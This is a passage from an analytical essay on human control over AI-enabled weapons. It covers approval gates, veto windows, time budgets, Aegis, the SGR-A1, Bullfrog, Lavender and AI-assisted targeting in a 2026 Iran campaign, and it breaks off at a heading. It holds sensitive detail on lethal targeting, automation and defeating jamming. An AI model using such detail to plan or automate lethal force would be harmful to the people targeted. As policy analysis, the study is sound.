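Davidovic holds that human control requires, at minimum, that someone's judgment be a key part of the explanation for what happened. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, and the prosecutor files charges. The officer's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the charges, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. An operator who approves a strike based on evidence that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

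Davidovic considers several replies. People exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, but once it has set its own sub-goals and drawn on its memory, their intentions may no longer explain the result. People could supervise the agent in real time, but it processes so much information that they would need another AI tool to follow it, and that tool would also have to interpret the information. People still make the final decision, but about a package whose contents they did not choose. Davidovic concludes that final approval in such cases provides little more than the appearance of human control, and that using these agents to combine intelligence in lethal operations cannot currently be justified. Because a ban seems unrealistic, Davidovic recommends better testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

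The argument is persuasive about legal judgment and answerability, which both depend on knowing why the evidence points to this target, but less so about catching errors. A prosecutor who can telephone a witness may discover the alibi despite the officer, and the post's operator can likewise telephone the neighbouring unit. One independent fact can be enough to stop a wrong engagement, even if the operator could not explain how the agent reached its conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out whether operators make such calls in practice.

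Human staff also select and interpret evidence before a commander sees it, and they make fatal mistakes. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Klare reports a preliminary military finding that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Accounts differ on whether AI had any role. Sources who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who compile target lists. Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system misidentified the school.

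An outdated map affects the person approving a strike in much the same way whether an analyst or an agent relied on it, because the target is labelled military either way. An analyst can at least explain afterwards which map they used and why, while an agent's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. In both cases, the approver is more likely to notice the error if the screen shows the date and origin of each important piece of evidence, and if at least one piece arrives by a route that the analyst or agent does not control. At the post, that means letting the operator point the camera, because the picture is no longer an independent check if an agent aims the camera, picks the frames and summarises what they show.

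## Designing the approval step

An independent camera picture is useful only if the operator can still prevent the launch after looking at it. That depends on the design of the approval step: what one approval covers, who gives it, how long it lasts, what cancels it, and what the system does if nobody answers. Systems that their makers describe in the same words differ most in what they do if nobody answers.

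### What happens if nobody answers

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of automation in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The version that engineers usually quote today has ten levels, shown here with equivalents at the post:

| Level | What the computer does | At the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator watches the sky and aims by hand |
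| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists all the effectors |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the jammer and the interceptor |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends the interceptor, which the operator launches from a separate panel |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | Approval gate |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
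| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The interceptor launches under pre-authorisation and an alarm sounds |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The operator has to open the log to learn of the launch |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | The software reports only the launches it rates as important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | The interceptor launches with no report and no stop button |

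Levels 5 and 6 on the scale can look almost identical on a screen, with one recommendation and two buttons, but if the operator doesn't respond, the system takes no action at level 5 and carries out the recommendation at level 6.

Suppose that in one month the post's software recommends launching an interceptor 50 times, 40 times against hostile drones and 10 times against friendly or civilian ones. The operator misses one prompt in ten because of a telephone call, a frozen screen or exhaustion. With a gate, the post launches nothing at four of the hostile drones. With a veto window, it launches at those four, but also at one friendly or civilian drone. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, and either design could be advertised as having a "human in the loop".

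Under the post's cost model, launching on silence has the lower expected cost in this example. An interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time, so the four launches that were not made would have averted $5.6 million of damage, while the one wrong launch causes an expected $3.5 million of harm. For a single drone, launching has the lower expected cost only when the probability that the drone is hostile is above about 72 per cent. Tonight's drone is at 60 per cent, so holding has the lower expected cost.

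There are still good reasons to hold fire when the operator does not answer, even above 72 per cent. The cost model leaves out the wreckage of hostile drones. Without an answer, nobody has made the legal judgment about the engagement, and nobody can explain it afterwards. The operator may also be silent because they are phoning the neighbouring unit about the same drone. A commander who wants launches to go ahead without an answer can pre-authorise them openly, with limits and under their own name, instead of treating a missed prompt as consent.

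In very fast engagements, the difference between the two designs may shrink. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that when such a system runs at machine speed, required approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. This plausibly describes the operator's experience, since there is time for little more than an objection. However, the default still determines whether the system fires if the operator freezes.

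Labels don't reliably show what a system does when nobody responds. Bode and Watts class both the approval gate and the veto as "on the loop", whereas the Congressional Research Service's scheme would normally put a gate "in the loop". Definitions of "semi-autonomous" vary too. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (National Academies, 2020) includes a definition that covers any unmanned system that can run by itself between human interactions, which is much broader than the Pentagon's. A specification can avoid these terms by stating, "If no authorised person answers within 15 seconds, the interceptor does not launch", which a tester can check by leaving the prompt unanswered.

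### Aegis and its modes

Aegis, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, describes the system's core as rapid reaction and automation that "minimizes operator dependency". Crews control Aegis partly by entering rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that define automatic actions against targets that meet set conditions.

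Ship combat systems generally have more than one mode. The Navy's standard for their manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires a description of manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways to pair threats with weapons. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a ship-defence system that either shows operators a "recommend engage" display or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. An anonymous online catalogue, *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, calls the Aegis mode that engages without human authorisation "Auto Special". The catalogue is a weak source, but in *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander, also describes Aegis as designed for autonomous operation.

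According to Montgomery, the standard peacetime practice is to make Aegis wait for an operator's permission. A key-operated "fire inhibit switch" can also disable the missile launchers. Montgomery objects to this practice with an invented scene in which a destroyer passes a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away. Aegis could have responded by itself, but the crew had set it to wait for permission, and they lose the ship.

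The scene is a good case against using the same approval step for every kind of threat. It is a weaker case against human control, because the captain chose that setting before the missiles appeared. In principle, a captain could use doctrine statements to allow automatic fire at objects that behave like supersonic anti-ship missiles and require permission for everything else. Montgomery also warns that an accidental launch in those waters could look like an attack on China, so full automation has its own dangers. People can also make the wrong decision, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner in 1988.

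Whether an Aegis ship has a human in the loop depends on its current mode, so the answer may change within an hour. An inspector has to find out which mode the ship is in, who may change it, and whether the operators' screens show it.

### The dispute over the SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for South Korea's border with the North, and had prototypes by 2006. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University stated that either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". In 2010 a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The project is highly classified, so outsiders cannot easily determine whether the gun can fire without a soldier.

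Both statements could be true if they describe different versions of the gun, or the same gun in two settings. "Cannot" might mean that the firing circuit stays open until a soldier closes a switch, or that someone has turned off an option in a menu. A unit could turn that option back on in seconds. If only a setting prevents unapproved fire, a reviewer should assess the gun as one that can fire without approval.

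According to public descriptions, the gun also treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy by default and requests a spoken access code. If the person does not give the code in time, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. A defector would not know the code, and a wounded soldier might be unable to speak.

### Who authorises the Bullfrog to fire

The Bullfrog, made by the Texas company Allen Control Systems, is a robotic mount that finds drones and aims a machine gun at them. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026 to add to a vehicle-mounted system that relies heavily on electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The maker says an operator must issue the command to fire, according to TechSpot.

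The official announcements offer little to confirm this. The press release on the selection from Allen Control Systems does not mention who authorises fire, and Military Times quotes no Marine Corps statement on the question. Other descriptions conflict, at least in their wording:

- In Fortune, Mathews (2025) described software that identifies drones and aims at them so that a human can shoot.
- Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop".
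- Eric B, in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, a post on a firearms blog, writes that it has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but that a human authorises every engagement.

These accounts conflict only if "autonomous" means that the gun can fire by itself, as well as search and aim. TechSpot's description, in which the software presents targets for approval, implies that the gun holds fire if nobody responds. "On the loop" usually implies that the gun fires unless the operator intervenes. The Marine Corps could resolve this by stating what the gun does in each mode when the operator doesn't respond.

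If the operator meets the five conditions for control, TechSpot goes too far in arguing that the final button press "means little" when AI selects, tracks and recommends the target. The operator may have enough time to decide on a single drone, since one flying at 20 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross the gun's 800-metre effective range.

The approval step would need to be much stricter if the targets were people. TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the Bullfrog gun switching to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against identifying people as targets. In a 2025 Reuters article, Jeans described the Bullfrog as a potential stationary sentry for military bases or the US–Mexico border. A mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing below the horizon would offer more protection than a policy, though it would also prevent the gun from hitting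 some low-flying drones.

### What one approval covers

The narrowest useful approval covers one track, one effector and one launch. It gives the operator the best chance to judge each drone, but it also produces the most prompts.

Approving targets as a group saves time. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes two-stage weapons in which a person selects a concentrated group of targets and each submunition then picks one without further human intervention. This is reasonable if everything in the group is a lawful target, as a column of tanks in a desert may be, but dangerous if the column includes an ambulance. If eight drones approached the post in formation, the operator could approve all eight at once, but the approval should list their track numbers so that the software cannot add the surveyor's drone if it flies into the formation.

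Pre-authorising an area for a set time is faster still, but it is safe only if the limits exclude everything the post should not hit. An approval of any scope also needs a rule for misses. If the post's first interceptor misses, launching a second should require a new approval, because the drone has moved since the first approval.

### Who approves, and whether one person is enough

The operator at the post can see the camera picture and answer quickly. A senior officer may know more about other units' flights and find it easier to refuse, but has to rely on what the operator passes on. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit researchers wrote with 49 contributors from technical, military, legal and political fields, defines agency as the ability to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, decide in time, and act in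 a way that affects its use. A colonel who receives a one-line summary may not be able to understand and foresee what the system will do, and a private whom everyone expects to say yes may not be able to affect its use. The approver should be the lowest-ranking person who meets all three conditions, because each step up the chain of command takes time.

A two-person rule requires two people to approve an action. It is best known from nuclear weapons, where it mainly prevents one person from launching alone. In engagement decisions, the main aim would be to catch mistakes, and this works only if the second person might disagree with the first.

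Suppose each approver answers nine prompts in ten and, when answering, refuses 70 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones. One approver lets through 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of the wrong recommendations. If two approvers work independently and both must approve, they let through 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7 per cent. However, they also approve only 66 per cent of the correct recommendations, compared with 81 per cent for one approver. If the second person copies the first, 27 per cent of the wrong recommendations still get through.

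Two people who share a screen tend to make the same mistakes, and a junior officer may hesitate to overrule a superior who has already said yes. The second approver should therefore have different evidence and decide before seeing the first approver's decision. The neighbouring unit's duty officer would be a good choice because they can find out whether that unit has lost a drone. One person should be able to cancel, even where a launch requires two approvals.

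### How long an approval lasts and what cancels it

An approval reflects the situation at the moment someone gave it. Scharre (2023), who annotated the Pentagon's directive for CNAS, notes that the original version limited engagements only by time, while the 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints.

The post shows why a time limit on approval is not enough. Suppose an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach the drone and an approval lasts 15 seconds. The operator approves 70 seconds after detection, when the drone is over the fields. The launcher sticks, so the interceptor leaves 14 seconds later, while the approval is still valid. It meets the drone over the village, 104 seconds after detection. The approval should have lapsed as soon as the predicted meeting point reached the houses.

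New information should also cancel an approval before launch. At the post, the software should withdraw it if:

- the track breaks, or merges with another track
- the drone identifies itself as friendly, or a neighbouring unit claims it
- the estimated probability that it is hostile falls by more than 10 percentage points
- the software changes the recommended effector.

The 10-point margin keeps small dips in the estimate from cancelling an approval. Without it, an estimate that flickered between 60 and 59 per cent would force the operator to approve the same launch repeatedly, and the operator would probably soon do so without looking.

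### Stopping an engagement after launch

Once the interceptor is in the air, it will strike unless the operator intervenes, so even the strictest approval gate becomes a veto window. The designer can preserve some control by letting the operator divert the interceptor to an empty field. The screen should show how many seconds remain to do this, and crews should practise it, because deciding to undo an approval is harder than it looks on a diagram.

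Experts disagree about how much power to intervene a person needs. A survey by Amanda Musco Eklund, which JURIST quotes, found proposals ranging from the ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". In one intermediate design, the interceptor turns away unless the operator confirms the attack again during flight. This restores the rule that no response means no attack, but an enemy who jammed the radio link could then defeat every interceptor, so lost links need their own rules. If nobody can recall a missile, the only human decision is the one before launch, which is a good reason to make that decision more demanding.

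### Control exercised before the engagement

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* supports Wood's case for controlling a weapon through limits set in advance. It argues that a commander's limits can matter more than last-minute interventions, and suggests that operators in some ways have less control than developers and commanders.

At the post, a target list could exclude anything larger than a small drone. A geographic limit could forbid interceptions over the village. Rules of engagement could require positive evidence that a drone is hostile, and tests could reveal that the classifier often mistakes survey drones for attack drones. According to JURIST, the safeguards that the chair of the UN expert group published in April 2026 are mostly of this kind: a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, a defined perimeter and timely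 deactivation. They do not include approval of each attack.

Training is also an early control, but its content matters. Defense and Munitions reports the maker's claim that more than 40 soldiers became fully qualified on the Bullfrog in under 30 minutes. That may be enough time to learn to operate the system, but it is hardly enough to learn when the software tends to be wrong.

For very fast defence, limits set in advance may be sufficient. If missiles are five seconds from a ship on an empty sea, and nothing else in the area flies so fast and so low, an operator who presses a button adds almost no judgment to the captain's. By early 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes for attacks too fast for a human response, but wide use does not prove that these systems are safe. Bode and Watts point out that the parameters people set for them can still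 work in unpredictable ways, and argue that technical and operational limits should not outweigh the human decision about a specific target. Their argument applies much better when an operator has 200 seconds than in the five-second case, where there may be no such decision to preserve.

Early limits cannot replace judgment about people, because the facts that protect a person may appear only in the last few seconds. A list drawn up at 18:00 cannot record that a soldier will raise both hands at 02:00. The SGR-A1 guards one of the most tightly closed strips of land in the world, which is about as strict as a geographic limit can be, yet it could still encounter a defector. A supporter of early control could reply that a frightened guard might also shoot the defector, but that is a reason to train and test guards, because a perimeter provides no way to recognise surrender.

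### A specification for the post

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend matching human authority to risk. AI may decide routine matters alone, needs supervision for moderate risks, and should only support a human decision when the stakes are high. They put autonomous weapons in the top group, which would include everything at the post. But the same principle can separate a jammer from a missile:

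| | Jammer | Interceptor | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Commander, in advance | Operator | Operator and the neighbouring unit's duty officer |
| What approval covers | Small drones not identified as friendly | One track, one launch | One track, one launch |
| If nobody answers | Jams | Holds | Holds |
| Approval lapses after | 4 hours | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Forbidden when | Drone is over the village or within 200 metres of it | Predicted interception is over the village | Predicted interception is over the village |
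| Once it has started | Anyone on duty can switch it off | Operator can divert it | Nobody can recall it |

The jammer has the loosest rule because it does the least expected harm, and the commander can define in advance where a falling drone would land on empty fields. The cost model gives the interceptor and the missile the same harm figure, but a second approver is justified for the post's missiles because they can also bring down aircraft with people on board and can't be recalled after launch.

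Some requirements apply to both gates. The approve button stays inactive until the camera picture is on the screen. Refusing takes one press, like approving, and the operator need not type a reason. A refused prompt returns only if the evidence has changed. The screen always shows which mode each effector is in, and only the commander can switch an interceptor to pre-authorisation, for ten minutes at a time.

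For tonight's drone, the jammer starts while the operator turns the camera toward it. If jamming fails, the operator can launch an interceptor until 80 seconds after detection and still hit the drone over the fields. Launches are then forbidden until 130 seconds, when an interceptor would meet the drone as it leaves the village. If the operator is still unsure at 80 seconds, waiting puts the depot at somewhat greater risk but leaves a second chance to launch at 130 seconds.

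### What the gate costs and how a poor one shows itself

The specification will let some hostile drones through. In the month with 50 interceptor recommendations, a post that launched on every recommendation would send interceptors at all 40 hostile drones. With the gate and the approver from the two-person example, who answers nine prompts in ten, it would launch at about 32. Because interceptors hit 70 per cent of the time, about five more hostile drones would get past. The gate would also prevent about seven of the ten wrong launches, which would save about five friendly or civilian drones.

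Using the post's figures, the gate adds about $11 million of damage and avoids about $26 million of harm. It pays for itself as long as wrongly hitting a drone does more than about $2 million of harm. This result depends heavily on the approver. If the operator refused only 20 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 70, the gate would avoid less than $10 million of harm and cost more than it saved. The commander could then no longer defend it as a safety measure, though answerability might still justify it.

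Some signs of a poor approval step are visible before any accident. Operators press approve as soon as the camera picture appears. The second approver always answers a second after the first, or calls to ask what the first one said. The unit leaves the interceptors pre-authorised long after a raid has ended. Operators on the same shift give different answers when asked what happens if they do nothing.

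If a unit's operators have refused nothing in six months, the software may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking its recommendations. The commander can test this during exercises by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong.

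## Time, numbers and lost communications

The post's specification assumes that the operator has time to look at the camera picture before answering. A designer can check this with simple arithmetic before anyone builds a screen.

### Working out the time budget

Suppose that on another night a faster drone approaches the post at 40 metres per second from the far side, where there are only fields. It flies low, so the radar detects it at 3 kilometres instead of 4. The post has to launch an interceptor before the drone is 1 kilometre away, because the drone covers that last kilometre in only 25 seconds and the interceptor takes about 20 to reach it.

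The drone takes 50 seconds to fly from 3 kilometres to 1. The software uses 15 of those seconds to classify it, and the launcher needs 5 to aim. The operator gets the other 30, which are the time budget:

$$T = \frac{d_{\text{detect}} - d_{\text{engage}}}{v} - t_{\text{machine}} = \frac{3000 - 1000}{40} - 20 = 30 \text{ seconds}$$

Here $d_{\text{detect}}$ is the distance at detection, $d_{\text{engage}}$ is the distance by which the post must launch, $v$ is the drone's speed and $t_{\text{machine}}$ is the time the machine's own steps take.

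The machine's steps take 20 seconds however fast the drone flies, so a faster drone reduces only the operator's time. If the drone's speed doubles to 80 metres per second, it covers the 2 kilometres in 25 seconds, and the operator has 5 seconds instead of 30. Slow classification also reduces the operator's time. At the original speed, if classification sometimes takes 25 seconds in heavy traffic, the operator then has only 20 seconds. An inspector should therefore time the machine's steps on a busy night and not rely on the supplier's average.

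Now suppose ten of these drones arrive together. One approver has 30 seconds to review them all, or 3 seconds each. A careful review takes 12 seconds: 5 to turn the camera, 4 to compare the picture with the software's label, and 3 to decide and press a button. One person can therefore finish two reviews in the time available, so reviewing all ten takes five people. The post has four interceptors and two missiles, so it could launch at no more than six drones, but someone still has to look at all ten to choose which six.

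The number of weapons in real systems is growing. Small Wars Journal reports that a Ukrainian drone maker is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs humans only at the last step. At 12 seconds per review, one person would need almost 13 minutes to approve 64 launches. To approve them all within the post's 30 seconds, the battery would need 32 approvers.

Automation can also save operators time. In June 2026 Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a successful combat test of an interceptor drone in the Kharkiv region. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) reports that the operator picks a target on the screen and clicks once, and the system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises it and homes in. Fedorov said this automates 95 per cent of the process. An operator who no longer has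 to fly the interceptor could use the time saved to check the target. But a commander could instead give the operator more targets, and each would then get no more attention than before.

Officials often give speed as the reason for reducing the human role. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of North American air defence, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make decisions "at the speed of relevance". The time budget can be used to test such claims case by case. There is time for a proper review of one drone at 40 metres per second, and of ten if the post has five approvers, so the number of approvers matters as much as the time available.

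### What each remedy gives up

There are several ways to deal with the ten drones, and each has a price:

| Remedy | Effect on the raid | What the post gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at 6.6 km | One approver can review all ten | Money for a distant sensor; clear pictures in the first seconds |
| Classify in 5 seconds | Three reviews each, so four approvers | Accuracy, because the software sees less of each track |
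| Add approvers | Five people can review all ten | Staff on every shift |
| Approve two groups of five | One approver, two reviews | A separate look at each drone |
| Jam first | About four drones left, so two approvers | Friendly radio links; control over where drones fall |
| Pre-authorise interceptors | No approver | Any human judgment about a particular drone |

Earlier detection does the least harm to human control. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 25 seconds, enough for two more reviews. However, a drone 6 kilometres away may be only a dot on the camera, and it may not be heading for the depot, so the first seconds are less useful than the last.

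Extra approvers help less than the table suggests if they all depend on the same evidence. Five operators sharing one camera can point it in only one direction at a time, and only one of them can telephone the neighbouring unit at once. The post would need more cameras and a live feed of the neighbour's flights. It would also need software that assigns each track to one person, or two people may review the same drone while another goes unreviewed.

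Grouped approval is riskier than the confidence in each target suggests. If ten drones are each 95 per cent likely to be hostile, and the chances are independent, an operator who approves the whole group has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one friendly or civilian drone.

Jamming first is attractive because it can leave fewer drones to review. If the jammer stops each drone with probability 0.6 and the operator needs 6 seconds to see which ones have stopped, an average of four of the ten remain, and two approvers can review four in the 24 seconds left. But more than four remain in over a third of raids, even if the jammer succeeds or fails independently against each drone. All ten may remain if they fly pre-programmed routes.

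Pre-authorisation is attractive because it always fits the time budget. A commander could allow it only when more drones arrive than the approvers can review, but an enemy who learned this rule could send a few cheap decoys to trigger the switch to automatic mode, perhaps while friendly drones are in the air. Under the post's existing rule, only the commander can make this switch, and only for ten minutes at a time, which limits this risk.

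If the launcher aimed while the operator was deciding, the operator would have 35 seconds instead of 30, which is still enough for only two reviews. Preparing the weapon early can also be dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes such a case in an April 2026 paper. After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the change triggered an automatic engagement of another friendly aircraft.

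The post could reasonably use the jammer first, have two approvers on nights when headquarters expects a raid, and allow brief pre-authorisation if too many drones remain. The specification should state how many drones trigger each measure, because nobody will have time to work it out during the 30 seconds.

### Whether a legal minimum of five seconds would help

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that this would make human involvement the default and require the military to justify each exception.

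ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people come to understand a situation. It argues that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and, closer to the subject, a Canadian defence report on tools for telling friend from foe. A driver has to work out where the other cars are in a familiar kind of scene, whereas the post's operator has to work out whose drone it is, which may not be clear from the screen however closely the operator looks.

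If the camera picture was already up, the operator could spot an obvious mistake within five seconds and press refuse, for example if the "attack drone" was a large bird or the track had jumped to a different object. They would rarely find a less obvious mistake, because they would not have time to telephone the neighbouring unit or compare the effectors, and they could hardly judge whether the harm would be excessive. If the camera still had to turn, the picture would arrive just as the time ran out.

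ARI partly concedes this. It calls the threshold the minimum possible time rather than the best amount, and says that operators also need training and a good interface. But it argues that when the whole engagement takes ten seconds or less, as in the Tornado shootdown, the operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so manual and automatic modes become much the same. A guaranteed five seconds seems unlikely to solve this problem.

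The proposal has two more practical gaps. A "decision window" could be a period in which the attack goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, rather than one in which someone must approve it. And if ten prompts are open for the same five seconds, each target gets a five-second window, but the approver has only half a second for each. A statute would have to require five seconds of one person's attention per target and state that an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal.

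A fixed minimum still has some merit because a court or an inspector can measure five seconds from a log, while "enough time for meaningful judgment" is open to dispute. It would also rule out designs that give people only a fraction of a second to approve an engagement. But suppliers may treat the legal minimum as sufficient and design for exactly five seconds. A better rule might require each programme to list the checks the approver must make, measure how long trained people take to make them, and provide that much time, but never less than five seconds. At the post, this rule would require 12 seconds.

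The exemption for defensive systems would probably cover the post, as well as ships facing missiles a few seconds away. The minimum would therefore apply mostly to attacks, where people usually have much more than five seconds unless someone has chosen to allow less.

### Planned strikes and chosen hurry

In a planned strike, the time available for each target depends on how many targets commanders want and how many people review them. If a headquarters wants 500 targets a day and each should get ten minutes, the review takes 83 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. With two reviewers, each target gets less than two minutes. Those reviewers may feel the same pressure as the operator at the post facing an incoming drone, but theirs comes from their superiors' decisions about targets and staffing.

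The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham. According to Common Dreams, a US news site, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Abraham told Democracy Now! that Lavender had produced a list of as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

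Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reports that early in the war, army officers had approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

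If the account is right, what the officer checked is a bigger problem than how long the check took. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but none of the men it had marked by mistake, however long the officer took. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit sampled its results and found them 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for 37,000 names, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list.

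The same article quotes an intelligence officer who described constant pressure to supply more targets, which suggests that policy caused the hurry. The time needed for longer checks also suggests this. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take 39 officers about a month. This is an upper limit, because not everyone on the list would have come up for a strike. A commander could argue for checking the most dangerous suspects first, because a fighter left alone for a month may kill people and experienced analysts are scarce. But these reasons hardly justify a check that cannot detect the most likely error.

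The IDF, Israel's military, rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

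The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over the reviews, because the army described what its rules require and the officer described what they did in practice. The army's statement gives no figure for how long a review takes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of the accounts published by Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy as the aim, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's account of their own practice, which is serious evidence but does not establish an average for the whole army.

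ARI's proposal would not have changed this practice. Twenty seconds is four times the proposal's minimum, and the strikes would probably not have counted as autonomous anyway, because an officer authorised each bombing.

### Tempo and review in the Iran campaign

Much less is public about how people reviewed targets in the US campaign against Iran in 2026. ARI reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude within Maven Smart System, and that automated targeting let them strike at a pace that people alone could not have sustained. Its evidence for the pace is thin. It cites a podcast for one claim, published on 2 March, two days after the bombing of the school in Minab. It cites works from 2014 and 2016, which predate the war, for another claim about faster target generation.

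Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) states that under current US practice, AI may help detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a human makes the final decision. It contrasts the AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war with fully autonomous weapons. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts could assess and reject the software's recommendations. Both may be right, since the article describes who had authority, while ARI questions whether they had the time and information to use it.

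It is reasonably well established that the US military used AI to help produce targets quickly and that its practice was to leave the final decision to people. The public record does not establish how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each one, or how many recommendations they rejected. In the exercises that CSIS described, a small cell with Maven matched a far larger one, so each target may have received about a hundredth of the staff time. Most of the time saved may previously have been spent searching images and copying data between programs, in which case the saving would not reduce human control, but outsiders cannot tell without separate figures for review time.

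### How jamming moves the decision into the weapon

A remotely controlled drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives commands the same way. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the picture freezes and the commands stop arriving. This tends to happen near the target, where the defender's jammers are close and the operator is far away. The operator therefore loses the picture in the last seconds, when it would be most informative, and has no time left to decide.

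The designer has to decide in advance what the weapon then does:

- It breaks off, by landing, returning or crashing somewhere safe.
- It finishes the attack on a target that a person has already chosen.
- It looks for a target itself.

The second option is already common. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that militaries have often used AI in the final stage of strikes that humans planned. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes drones that navigate on their own, keep working under jamming and complete the strike once a person has chosen the target. Ukraine is buying more of this technology. Its defence ministry tested seven companies' modules for automatically guiding drones onto moving ground targets and recommended six of the companies for purchase, according to Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026).

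The third option goes further. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a Russian drone that searches for, recognises and attacks targets without any communication channel. It has no radio link that could be jammed to stop it. The summary also reports that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets.

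ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a weapon that needs an operator may become useless when the link fails. It also points out that nobody can then correct the weapon's errors. The argument is much stronger for finishing an attack on a chosen target than for choosing a new one. A drone that only has to follow the truck its operator picked can defeat most jamming without selecting a target itself. Some drones in Ukraine also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Neither solution helps an attacker who does not know where the targets are, which is the main attraction of letting a drone search.

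If a weapon finishes a chosen attack after losing its link, nobody can call it off if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck. The risk grows with the time between losing the link and striking. The post's interceptor flies for only about 20 seconds, so a sensible rule would let it continue if its camera still has the approved drone in view, and otherwise send it into an empty field. A weapon that can circle for an hour needs a stricter rule. The approver's location also matters, because an operator connected to the launcher by cable can still approve or refuse a launch during jamming, while a senior officer at a distant headquarters may lose contact before answering.

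### What the machines decided near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

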